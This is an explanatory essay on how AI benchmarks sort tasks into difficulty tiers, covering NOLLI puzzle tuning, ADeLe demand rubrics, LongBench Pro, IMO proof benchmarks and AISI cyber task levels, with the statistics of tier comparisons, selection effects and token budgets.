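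NOLLI has 15 puzzle types, ten in both English and Korean and five only in Korean. That makes 25 tasks with three tiers each, or 75 combinations of task and tier. Gemini's pass rate was on target in 72 of them, but 51 of those 72 were on target because the researchers kept adjusting them until they were. The other 24 of the 75 were Korean versions of puzzles tuned in English, and they used the English settings without further adjustment. Of these, 21 were on target and three were between 2 and 7 points too easy.

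Stopping as soon as a result is on target also means that some settings are accepted by luck. If a setting's true pass rate were 62 percent, a test of 100 puzzles would give a score of 60 or less more than a third of the time, and the researchers would accept it as Medium. They checked for this by generating 50 new puzzles for each of 24 combinations. Gemini 3 Flash was on target in 20 and missed by at most 7 points in the other four. The tuning held up well, since even perfectly tuned settings would put only about 21 of the 24 on target with samples of 50.

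The tiers would be of little use if the order of difficulty were different for other models. Choi and colleagues compared 12 models on 25 tasks, or 300 model-task pairs, after excluding three models that solved almost nothing. Accuracy fell from Easy to Medium and again from Medium to Hard in 255 pairs, or 85 percent, and in 94 percent if ties count. One exception was Opus 4.8 on Kinship, a puzzle about Korean words for relatives, where it scored 59 percent on Easy, 54 on Medium and 77 on Hard.

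The tiers therefore keep the same order of difficulty for most other models, but the pass rates differ. GPT-5.5 averaged 95 percent across the three tiers of Cipher, a decoding puzzle, in English, while Qwen3.5-27B solved none of the Korean Cipher puzzles in any tier. The first result is near the ceiling and the second is at the floor, so the tiers barely separate easier puzzles from harder ones in either case.

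### Changing the reference model

Choi and colleagues repeated the tuning on four tasks with two other reference models, Qwen3.5-27B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and both could reach the targets. The table gives the Easy, Medium and Hard pass rates for the puzzles tuned to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

| Task | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (reference) | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal DAG (tracing chains of events), English | 70 / 57 / 23 | 90 / 75 / 32 | 88 / 68 / 27 |
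| Time (calendar arithmetic), Korean | 65 / 42 / 29 | 77 / 54 / 43 | 67 / 37 / 21 |
| Cipher, English | 82 / 55 / 21 | 73 / 11 / 6 | 47 / 15 / 14 |
| Cipher, Korean | 73 / 60 / 20 | 98 / 95 / 35 | 11 / 18 / 0 |

Two reference models and four tasks gave eight sets of tiers. In seven of them, every model scored highest on Easy and lowest on Hard. In the eighth, Qwen scored higher on Medium than on Easy, and all three of its scores were close to the floor.

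The Cipher rows also show that a level can depend heavily on the reference. Gemini scored 11 percent on DeepSeek's Medium tier in English and 95 percent in Korean, so no single difficulty number for "Medium Cipher" could describe both models.

Qwen had solved none of the original Korean Cipher puzzles, so to tune the tiers to it, the researchers mixed in a much simpler kind that only required reversing a string of text. Qwen solved these 92 to 98 percent of the time. They made up 80 percent of the Easy tier, 54 percent of Medium and 27 percent of Hard, and Qwen scored 75, 53 and 25 percent on those tiers.

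Those averages are on target, but hardly any of the puzzles are of medium difficulty for Qwen. Puzzles that Qwen almost always or almost never solves provide little information about its ability. The Medium tier would provide only about 2.6 units of information per 100 items, compared with 25 if Qwen solved each item half the time. Hitting a target average pass rate therefore doesn't ensure that a tier measures the reference model precisely. To check that, designers would need to have the model attempt each item several times.

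### Structural size

The easiest way to assign a task to a difficulty tier is to count something in it. NOLLI's tiers come from measured pass rates instead, so Choi and colleagues could check whether the harder puzzles were also bigger. They were in eight of the 15 puzzle types. As difficulty increased, the obvious measure of size stayed the same or didn't rise steadily in five types, and it shrank in two.

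Every Sudoku has the same nine-by-nine grid, whatever its difficulty. In the English Cipher puzzles, the hidden text gets shorter, from 20–24 letters on Easy to 6–10 on Hard, but the Hard puzzles use two layers of encryption instead of one. Gemini's pass rate falls from 75 to 23 percent. In Kinship, the chain of family relations a model has to follow shrinks from four or five links to two or three, while the irrelevant remarks in the conversation increase from 15 to 112. Gemini's pass rate falls from 77 to 31 percent.

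The researchers decided which settings to change, so the count of seven exceptions partly reflects their choices. A longer chain of relations might well be harder if the number of irrelevant remarks stayed the same. Still, a designer who sorted these puzzles by size alone would put many in the wrong tier.

Size can also affect some models much more than others. *LongBench Pro* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on documents of 8,000 to 256,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Most models did worse as the documents got longer, but Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 74.5 on the shortest and 71.8 on the longest. Researchers would have learned little about that model from tiers based on length.

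### Rubrics of what a task demands

A rubric describes what a task at each level requires. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics for their method, ADeLe (annotated demand levels). The rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, five areas of knowledge, and two other features that make a task harder, its unfamiliarity and its volume. Each rubric runs from 0 (no demand) to 5+ and includes three sample tasks for every level.

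On the knowledge scale, levels 1 to 5 correspond approximately to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. From education statistics, the researchers estimated that about one person in 10^(l−1) can answer a question at level l, which is one in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They applied the same rule of thumb to the other scales without testing it on people, so the levels are still a form of expert judgement.

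GPT-4o then applied the rubrics to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. To check its ratings, five of the researchers rated a sample of 900 items, settling large disagreements by discussion. GPT-4o's agreement with their ratings averaged 0.86 on an index where values above 0.7 count as good.

A model's ability on each of the same scales is the level at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no higher level on any other scale. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 had an ability of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It solved 90.5 percent of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that typically demand level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It solved 13.3 percent of the hard part of OlymMATH, an olympiad-style test with typical demands around level 4 and sometimes 5.

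The researchers also used the demand levels to predict which questions each of 15 models would solve. They scored the predictions by how often a question the model solved had a higher predicted chance of success than one it failed. Guessing would score 0.5. The predictions scored 0.84, and still scored 0.75 on whole benchmarks that the prediction program had not seen.

For comparison, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues also had GPT-4o give each question a single difficulty rating from 1 to 5, which is close to what ordinary tiers provide. Forecasts from that rating reached 0.73, and 0.70 on unseen benchmarks, so one general label captures a good part of what makes a question hard. The detailed profile improves the forecasts, but by less on new benchmarks. It can also explain why different models fail different tasks in the same tier, for example because one task requires specialist chemistry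 and another a long chain of logic.

ADeLe's levels don't change when new models arrive. But it had few good questions at level 5 or above, and the researchers expect to need higher levels as models improve.

### Using the results of many models

Fitted difficulty comes from the item response models of the previous section. Designers can divide the difficulty scale into tiers or use it to check their expectations about which items are hard. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark whose tasks each combine several kinds of thinking, compares fitted difficulties across its categories. Quantitative reasoning items were the hardest on average, and items about obeying constraints were clearly the easiest.

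This method needs results from many models, and it can't assign a finite difficulty to an item that none of them solves. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues add that the estimates depend heavily on which models and items researchers include, so the estimates go out of date quickly.

A panel is a simpler way to use several models. Chen and colleagues sorted the 1,500 items of LongBench Pro, a test of understanding long documents in English and Chinese, with a panel of 15. It had five strong models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, five middling ones and five weak ones. They applied these rules in order:

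1. An item is Extreme if at most one strong model answers it correctly.
2. Of the remaining items, those that at most one middling model answers correctly are Hard.
3. Of the items still left, those that at most one weak model answers correctly are Moderate.
4. All other items are Easy.

Using five models at each stage makes the result depend less on the quirks of any one model. Oddly, the order of the rules means that an item counts as Hard if all five strong models and all five weak models solve it but only one middling model does. The rules for Extreme and Hard don't use the weak models' results, although the rule for Moderate requires nearly all the weak models to fail.

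### Whether tiers based on model failures are circular

If designers define a hard tier as the items that certain models failed, those models are bound to do badly on it. Their low scores are then no evidence that the items are hard.

Luck makes the problem worse when a designer assigns tiers from one model's results on a single run. This creates a selection effect, because items are placed in the Hard tier partly due to the model's bad luck. Suppose a model has a 50 percent chance of solving each of 100 items, so that all of them are equally difficult for it. On one run it fails about 50, and the designer puts those in a Hard tier and the rest in an Easy tier. The model's recorded scores are 0 percent on Hard and 100 percent on Easy, but on a second run it will score around 50 percent on both.

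The effect is smaller when the items really differ. Suppose the model has a 90 percent chance on 50 of the items and a 10 percent chance on the other 50. It again fails about 50 on the first run, 5 from the easier group and 45 from the harder one. On a second run it will solve 4.5 of each on average, or 9 of the 50, which is 18 percent. In general, the expected pass rate on the second run is

Σp(1 − p) / Σ(1 − p)

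where p is the model's chance on each item and the sums run over all the items. The top of the fraction is the information formula from the previous section. Items that suit a model well, with pass rates near 50 percent, are therefore also the ones whose labels depend most on luck.

Using a panel of models reduces the role of luck. If five models each have a 50 percent chance of solving an item, independently, there is a 19 percent chance that at most one of them solves it, compared with a 50 percent chance that a single model fails it.

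LongBench Pro's scores still show signs of circularity. They include partial credit, so they can be well above zero even on items that few models answer correctly.

| Model | Place in the panel | Extreme | Hard | Moderate | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Strong | 50.8 | 81.0 | 82.0 | 84.4 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 40.1 | 56.6 | 61.6 | 78.3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | None | 31.6 | 35.9 | 39.3 | 65.1 |
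| Qwen3-8B | Weak | 33.5 | 37.1 | 30.2 | 67.1 |

GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-8B both score about 44.5 overall. GPT-OSS-20B, which was not on the panel of models used to set the tiers, does better on Moderate than on Hard, as expected. Qwen3-8B does 7 points worse on Moderate than on Hard. Chen and colleagues built the Moderate tier from items that the weak panel models failed. Among the seven models with overall scores between 44 and 46, the four outside the panel score an average of 2.7 points higher on Moderate than on Hard, while the three on the panel score an average of 4.0 points lower.

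Selection doesn't fully explain the pattern, though, because some even weaker models outside the panel, such as Mistral Small 3.2, also score lower on Moderate than on Hard. The labels weren't based on these models' results, so the Moderate items must really be difficult for models of that kind. For stronger models outside the panel, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scores fall in the intended order across all four tiers.

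Designers can respond to the objection by running the models again and by testing models that had no part in the selection. A fresh run removes the luck, but it doesn't help if a model fails the same items every time. Suppose two models can each answer half the questions on a test, and whether one can answer a question is unrelated to whether the other can. If the designer keeps only the questions that the first model failed, that model will score zero on every run, while the second will score about 50 percent. The comparison is fair only if the ranking leaves out the first model.

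NOLLI meets both conditions fairly well. Choi and colleagues tested their settings on newly generated puzzles, which is stricter than a second run on the old ones. Gemini 3 Flash is not among the 15 models they rank, so the 255 pairs in which accuracy fell from tier to tier all come from models that had no influence on the settings. LongBench Pro ranks its panel models alongside the others, and its five strong models also drafted the questions. Annotators considered a draft question challenging if at least one of those five got it wrong.

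Even testing a tier on models that weren't used to select its items is not a fully independent check, because different models may share the same weaknesses. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* found that models agreed with each other about which spelling puzzles were hard more than any of them agreed with human solvers, although the two comparisons used somewhat different measures. A tier that stays hard for new models is therefore useful for comparing models of the present kind, but its items may not be hard for people or for models built differently.

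## What separate tier scores can reveal

Two models can earn the same total on a benchmark by solving different tasks. In this invented example, a benchmark has 60 easy, 30 medium and 10 hard tasks, and both models solve 73 of the 100.

| Tier | Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 60 | 59 | 54 |
| Medium | 30 | 14 | 14 |
| Hard | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 73 | 73 |

A leaderboard with only the totals would show a tie. The tier scores suggest that A is more dependable on routine tasks and that B can do some tasks that A can't. That would matter to anyone choosing between them for a particular job.

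### Whether the difference could be luck

Ten hard items is a small sample. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small sets of pass-or-fail results, gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if the two models were equally good at hard items. The models made 20 attempts in total and succeeded five times. Five successes can fall among 20 attempts in 15,504 ways, and in 252 of those, or 1.6 percent, all five belong to B. The opposite split, with all five belonging to A, is equally likely, so the p-value is about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

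But a researcher who looks at three tiers has three chances of finding a fluke. The simplest correction multiplies the p-value by the number of comparisons, which raises it to about 0.10. On the easy tier, where A leads by five items, the p-value is 0.11 even before correction. So the scores are only weak evidence of a difference between the models. A researcher who had said in advance that only the hard tier mattered would not need the correction.

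Fisher's test also treats the results as two separate samples, although both models took the same ten items. A paired test uses only the five items on which the models disagree, all of which B solved. If each disagreement were equally likely to favor either model, all five would favor the same model one time in 16, so the p-value is 0.06 before any correction. With 20 hard items and the same solve rates (none for A, ten for B), Fisher's test would give a p-value of 0.0004.

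Item response theory gives another reason for caution. In the one-parameter model, the estimate of ability depends only on how many items a model solves, not which ones. A and B would get the same estimate, and a researcher who trusted the theory would attribute their different profiles to chance. In the two-parameter model, B would get a higher estimate than A if the hard items had higher discriminations. Tier scores therefore add evidence about ability beyond the total score only if items discriminate unequally or if a single ability doesn't fully describe the models. They can still be useful for finding out how often a model succeeds at tasks of a certain difficulty.

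### What the argument for tiers assumes

The argument that easy tiers will separate weak models and hard tiers strong ones has five premises:

1. The items within a tier are of similar difficulty.
2. Some tier lies near each model's ability.
3. That tier has enough items.
4. The tiers measure the same skill.
5. The tiers have the same order of difficulty for all models.

If a tier mixes trivial items with impossible ones, its score hardly changes over a wide range of ability. Almost every model would score 50 percent on a medium tier with 15 of each. The Korean Cipher puzzles tuned to Qwen came close to this.

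A model's ability may also fall between two tiers. Suppose a benchmark has 100 items of difficulty −4 and 100 of difficulty 4, and two models have abilities of 0 and 1. In the one-parameter model, they would score 98.2 and 99.3 percent on the easy tier and 1.8 and 4.7 percent on the hard tier. Neither tier separates them well, but items of difficulty 0.5 would, with scores of about 38 and 62 percent.

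A well-placed tier still needs enough items to distinguish between models. If two models pass 40 and 60 percent of a ten-item tier, the standard error of the 20-point gap is 22 points. The tier would need about 46 items for that gap to reach 1.96 standard errors. This requirement is the easiest to check, since checking it takes only the tier's size and the scores, and small hard tiers often fail it.

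It is harder to check whether the tiers measure the same skill. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang et al., 2025) introduced a set of olympiad benchmarks that shows the problem. One of them, IMO-AnswerBench, has 400 short-answer problems. Its levels are based on the IMO, where each day's paper has three problems of increasing difficulty. IMO-Easy problems are as hard as the first problem of a day, IMO-Medium problems are as hard as the second, and IMO-Hard problems are at least as hard as the third. Pre-IMO problems are easier than all of these. The table shows how many problems each subject has at each level and how OpenAI's GPT-5 scored in September 2025.

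| Subject | Pre-IMO | IMO-Easy | IMO-Medium | IMO-Hard | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 11 | 46 | 32 | 11 | 69.9% |
| Combinatorics | 4 | 19 | 31 | 46 | 46.4% |
| Geometry | 13 | 44 | 32 | 11 | 74.8% |
| Number theory | 2 | 20 | 31 | 47 | 71.2% |

Combinatorics and number theory account for 93 of the 115 IMO-Hard problems but only 6 of the 30 pre-IMO ones. If a model's scores fell from level to level, the change of subject could explain part of the drop. A model that was weak only at combinatorics would look weak at hard problems in general.

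The labels don't seem to mean the same thing across subjects either. Number theory has more than four times as many IMO-Hard problems as algebra, yet 10 of the 13 models scored higher on number theory. A designer could avoid this confusion by giving every level the same mix of subjects, or by comparing levels only within a subject.

Finally, the order of difficulty of the tiers may differ between models. In the NOLLI puzzles, the expected order held for 85 percent of model-task pairs. For the other pairs, a good score on Hard did not imply a good score on Medium. Researchers who save money by testing strong models only on the hard tier assume that those models would have passed the easier ones.

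### Basic and Advanced proofs

IMO-ProofBench, from the same team, asks for complete proofs and has two tiers of 30 problems each. The Basic tier runs from pre-IMO to IMO-Medium, and most of its problems are rephrased from existing ones. Luong and colleagues thought standard IMO problems might be too hard for most models of the time, so they designed Basic for models at an early stage and recommended moving on to Advanced once a model did well enough on Basic.

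The Advanced tier consists of five complete six-problem exams. IMO medallists wrote three of them from scratch. The fourth is an altered version of the 2024 IMO, and the fifth is the unaltered 2025 USAMO, the American olympiad. A complete exam includes easy problems as well as hard ones, so the two tiers overlap in difficulty.

Human experts marked each proof from 0 to 7, as at the real olympiad. The suggested marks were 7 for a complete proof, 6 for one with minor errors, 1 for some relevant progress and 0 for anything less, but the experts could award any whole number. A correct answer earns few points without a sound argument. A short-answer benchmark would have marked OpenAI's o3 correct on one Basic problem, which asks for all functions with a certain property. o3 found the right function but checked only straight-line functions before declaring it the unique solution.

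The table shows each model's share of the available marks in tests between July and September 2025. The last three columns break down the Advanced score by where the problems came from.

| Model | Basic (30) | Advanced (30) | New problems (18) | IMO 2024, altered (6) | USAMO 2025 (6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 11.9% | 2.9% | 0.0% | 2.4% | 11.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 18.6% | 4.3% | 6.3% | 2.4% | 0.0% |
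| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 19.5% | 7.1% | 4.0% | 2.4% | 21.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 27.1% | 4.8% | 6.4% | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 29.0% | 3.8% | 6.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 33.3% | 5.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% | 4.8% |
| o4-mini (high reasoning) | 37.6% | 11.4% | 8.7% | 7.1% | 23.8% |
| Grok 4 | 46.7% | 18.6% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 23.8% |
| o3 | 54.8% | 20.5% | 15.1% | 4.8% | 52.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.2% | 17.6% | 15.9% | 7.1% | 33.3% |
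| GPT-5 | 59.0% | 20.0% | 15.9% | 33.3% | 19.0% |
| Grok 4 (heavy) | – | 23.3% | 11.1% | 7.1% | 76.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with repeated self-checking | 69.5% | 24.8% | 17.5% | 19.1% | 52.4% |
| Deep Think (Gemini 2.5) | 83.8% | 37.6% | 31.7% | 40.5% | 52.4% |
| Deep Think (IMO Gold) | 89.0% | 65.7% | 61.1% | 76.2% | 69.0% |

Grok 4 (heavy) has no Basic score because the service was too unstable. Three of its Advanced problems count as zero because repeated queries failed, and Claude Sonnet 4 has one such zero in each tier. Grok 4 (heavy) averaged 25.9 percent on the 27 Advanced problems it did answer, which would place it above the self-checking version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

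The first six models in the table show a floor effect on Advanced. Their Basic scores range from 12 to 33 percent, but their Advanced scores all lie between 3 and 7 percent. Each tier has 210 marks, so they earned between 6 and 15 marks on Advanced, a range of 9 marks, which is little more than a complete proof is worth. On Basic, the range is 45 marks.

The order of these six models on Advanced therefore means very little. Kimi-K2-Instruct comes first, although it was fourth of the six on Basic, and it earned 9 of its 15 marks on the USAMO problems. The Advanced scores alone would not have shown that Qwen3-235B was probably much better at proofs than Claude Opus 4.

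The Basic tier is less useful for comparing the strongest models, but the Advanced tier helps. The next table compares three pairs of models. Because each proof earns between 0 and 7 marks, the formula for right-or-wrong items gives an upper limit on the standard error of each score. Each error in the table combines the two models' limits as if their scores were independent. These errors are probably too large, because both models attempted the same problems.

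| Comparison | Lead on Basic, in points | Standard error | Lead on Advanced, in points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B over Claude Opus 4 | 21 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro over Grok 4 | 9 | 13 | −1 | 10 |
| Deep Think (IMO Gold) over Deep Think (Gemini 2.5) | 5 | 9 | 28 | 12 |

Qwen's lead over Claude Opus 4 is about two standard errors on Basic and less than half a standard error on Advanced. The two Deep Think models show a clear gap only on Advanced, so neither tier alone would have separated both pairs. These are favourable examples from a table with many possible pairs, so each comparison is weaker evidence than one planned in advance.

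Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Grok 4 by 18 marks on Basic but trails it by 37 marks to 39 on Advanced. These gaps are too small to show that Gemini is better at moderate problems and Grok at hard ones. The Basic gap is smaller than its standard error, and the experts could have erased the Advanced gap by judging a single proof a little differently. GPT-5 also leads o3 on Basic and trails it on Advanced, by one mark.

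### Familiar problems and stubborn easy ones

The Advanced score may measure familiarity with the problems as well as skill at hard proofs. Grok 4 (heavy) earned 76 percent of the marks on the USAMO problems, which were already public, and 11 percent on the new ones. The gap is more than three standard errors, even though there are only six USAMO problems. If those problems were simply easier, every model should have done much better on them, but GPT-5 scored 19 percent on them and 16 percent on the new ones. Luong and colleagues suggest that some models had overfitted, meaning their skill was tied too closely to problems like those they had trained on.

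The best model's score may also partly reflect selection. Google used the benchmark while developing Gemini Deep Think, and its researchers ran 170 internal systems on the Advanced tier. Choosing among many systems by their results on the same 30 problems tends to favour whichever happens to suit those problems. The model did almost as well on the new problems as on the USAMO, which is evidence that it hadn't memorised solutions. This doesn't rule out selection, because the new problems were part of the same benchmark.

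All 14 models with two scores did better on Basic than on Advanced, which supports the order of the tiers. The tiers were a less reliable guide to the difficulty of individual problems. Every model failed the same two Basic problems at the pre-IMO level, although Luong and colleagues describe both as standard and easy for people who train for olympiads. One is an inequality in three variables, on which no model earned any partial credit. The other requires a proof that a sequence of recolourings can never reach a certain pattern, and no model found a quantity that stays constant throughout.

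A model that failed those two problems and wrote perfect proofs for the other 28 would score 93 percent on Basic. Gemini Deep Think's 89 percent was therefore closer to the practical ceiling than it looks. The two problems added nothing to the comparison between models and, for these models, belonged in a much harder tier.

The official leaderboard covers only the Advanced tier. In November 2025 it gained four models: GPT-5 Pro (28.6 percent), Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning (both 18.6 percent), and GPT-5.1 (7.1 percent). GPT-5.1 scored 13 points lower than its predecessor, GPT-5, but the gap is only about 1.5 standard errors. A Basic score would have provided a second comparison, on a tier where GPT-5 scored far from both 0 and 100 percent. These results are about a year old and don't show how current models would rank.

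Anyone who wants to test newer models must either hire expert markers or rely on an automatic one. The team built an automatic marker from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and across the 14 models its average marks correlated with the experts' marks at 0.96 on Basic and 0.93 on Advanced. Its most common disagreements with the experts were between "incorrect" and "partial", worth 0 and 1 mark in the guidelines. A one-mark difference is trivial for a strong model, but a few such disagreements could change the order of models that earn 6 to 15 marks in the whole tier.

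### Four levels of cyber task

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. Many of its tests are capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model has to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a test system. A program can mark the attempt because the text proves that the model succeeded. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, defines four difficulty levels by the skill and experience a person would need. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives the number of tasks at each level for 70 of the 96 tasks in its suite.

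| Level | Person who could typically do the tasks | Tasks in the subset |
|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Someone with technical training but little or no knowledge of security, such as a data analyst | 18 |
| Apprentice | Someone with 1–3 years of professional experience in security | 25 |
| Practitioner | Someone with 3–10 years of experience, or a specialist in one area | 19 |
| Expert | Someone with at least 10 years of experience and deep knowledge of several areas | 8 |

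The definitions are not entirely consistent. The summary of the December 2025 publication puts the apprentice level at less than one year of experience, while its glossary gives one to three years.

In late 2023, the best models succeeded in fewer than 9 percent of attempts at apprentice tasks, and by late 2025 they succeeded in half. No model completed an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 percent of attempts at expert tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* reports a success rate above 85 percent for the same model on apprentice tasks.

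No single level would have been useful for the whole period from 2023 to 2026. Every model scored zero on the expert tasks until 2025, so those tasks could not distinguish between models before then. The apprentice tasks gave little information about the models of 2023, and will soon give little about the newest ones as scores approach the maximum. AISI could follow progress throughout on one suite because harder levels became useful as the models improved.

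A single average would have made the most recent change look small. Expert tasks are 8 of the 70 in the subset, so a rise from 0 to 73 percent at that level adds only about 8 points to the overall pass rate. A reader of the average might have mistaken the first success at expert tasks for a modest improvement at the apprentice level. (How much a hard tier should count towards a total is a separate problem, and later FrontierMath results make it more pressing.)

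### Why the four scores are not on one scale

The four success rates in the April 2026 results can't be read as one falling curve from the easiest level to the hardest, because AISI did not give the models the same token budget at every level. A token budget is the amount of text a model may process and produce while attempting a task. It was 2.5 million tokens at the two lower levels and 50 million at the two upper ones.

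Claude Mythos Preview's success rate was at least 12 percentage points lower on expert tasks than on apprentice tasks, even though it had 20 times as many tokens for the expert tasks. With equal budgets, the difference would probably have been larger. The published rates aren't enough to calculate how much larger, because extra tokens may help much more with some tasks than with others. AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms that higher token limits change both models' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

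Larger token budgets may also explain part of the rise in expert-level scores from zero to 73 percent. AISI's chart of results with 50 million tokens begins with models from August 2025, and earlier models may have had smaller budgets. The extra tokens probably don't account for most of the rise, given how much the same models improved at the apprentice level, where the limit stayed at 2.5 million.

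Comparing models within a level is safer. In April, every model on the chart of expert tasks had the same token limit and made five attempts at each task, so the differences between their scores aren't due to unequal limits. For the July comparison, AISI used 2.5 million tokens at all four levels, so those scores are better suited to comparing levels as well as models.

The small number of expert tasks also makes the scores imprecise. AISI calculates its standard errors from the success rates of separate tasks, so five attempts at one task don't count as five tasks. On eight tasks, a success rate of 73 percent could have a standard error of up to 16 points. That is precise enough to show that a model scores above the floor, but not to rank two models at 65 and 80 percent.

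Despite the level's name, a model that completes most expert tasks has not shown the all-round competence of someone with ten years in the field. AISI says even its expert tasks test specific skills in isolation, whereas real operations require dozens of connected steps. It therefore runs separate simulations of whole networks, and its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two models solved the hardest of these in every completed run. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* notes that human performance is also an imperfect guide to which tasks are hard for models.

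AISI's July comparison measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lagged behind the best closed ones. GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model it had tested, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. As in the example of models A and B, an equal average could have hidden a model that was better at easy tasks but failed at expert ones. AISI found that the models performed about equally at all four levels, which makes this unlikely, although a moderate difference at the expert level could have gone unnoticed because it had only eight tasks. Each open model also matched the same closed models when AISI used all 96 tasks and a limit of 50 million tokens.

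## What a near-zero score says about a model's ability

A model that fails every task in a hard tier may be unable to do such tasks at all. But a model that succeeds once in 200 attempts will usually also score zero if the testers stop after 50. A model that needs more time or text than the test allows will score zero too, and any model will if the tasks are broken or the answer key is wrong. More attempts can reveal a small success rate, and a larger token budget can help a model that ran out of tokens, but broken tasks and wrong answer keys have to be fixed.

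### How much a run of failures rules out

Testing can't prove that an ability is completely absent, but it can limit how large the success rate might be. If a model's true success rate is p, it will fail n independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

A model that fails all 30 of its attempts at a task could still have a true success rate of up to 9.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 100 failures in 100 attempts, the upper limit falls to 3 percent. For n attempts without a success, the limit is about 3/n, so it takes about 300 straight failures to show that the rate is below 1 percent and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1 percent.

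A near-zero success rate can matter when a model can make many attempts and success is easy to check. A model that succeeds 2 percent of the time has an 87 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent tries. That may be enough for a hacker who needs to break into a system only once, or for a mathematician with a program that checks proofs.

The formula assumes independent attempts, so repeated attempts at the same few tasks provide weaker evidence than the same number of attempts at different tasks. Suppose a model fails five attempts at each of the eight expert tasks in AISI's cyber suite. If all 40 failures were independent, the upper limit on its success rate would be 7 percent. If the five attempts at a task always had the same result, the test would amount to eight attempts, and the limit would be 31 percent.

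Short tests sometimes miss a model's small success rate. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) tested OpenAI's GPT-3 family on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. Earlier papers had presented arithmetic as an ability that only the larger models had. With many more test problems, all the models, including the smallest, scored above chance on both tasks.

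### Larger token budgets

Until late 2025, testers had some reason to keep token budgets small, because models tended to lose track of long tasks and mostly wasted extra tokens. The AI Security Institute's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* tests whether this was still true. AISI and Irregular, an AI security company, each ran some of their private cyber tasks on models released by the end of November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (a turn is one round of model output and response from the test system). Both used software that condensed the earlier history so a model could keep working after its memory filled up.

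Success rates rose with the token budget for both older and newer models, and the newer ones gained more. Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have recorded zero on those tasks. Irregular reports that success on its hard tasks rose from near zero to roughly 60 percent, but that gain came from newer models, not a larger budget.

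In AISI's results, each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In the study's example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent with 50 million, a gain of about 5 points per doubling. If the same trend continued downwards, the model would score zero at about 1 million tokens.

The samples were too small to give precise success rates, and the researchers could not fully separate the models' contribution from that of the software around them. Testing with a larger budget also costs more. An attempt with AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10 on average, and some of Irregular's hardest tasks cost nearly $100 per attempt.

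The effect also occurs outside cyber tasks, but it varies a great deal. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger budgets than usual on five other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
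| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two software benchmarks started with generous token budgets, so their small gains don't show that tokens are unimportant for programming. On HealthBench, by contrast, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference. The FrontierMath result is rough because it comes from only 12 problems, and 11.7 points is less than a problem and a half.

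On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving early as the budget grew, while the newer ones generally kept improving. A small budget can therefore create its own floor effect and hide progress between generations.

Not all of the gain reflects ability that the usual test failed to measure. McFadyen and colleagues let a model submit up to 999 answers to a problem and counted it as solved if any answer was right. In half of the runs, they also told the model whether each answer was correct. On Humanity's Last Exam, answers after the first raised the success rate by 25 points with this feedback and by 9 without it. A person who doesn't already know the answer can't give such feedback, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how the model would do in ordinary use.

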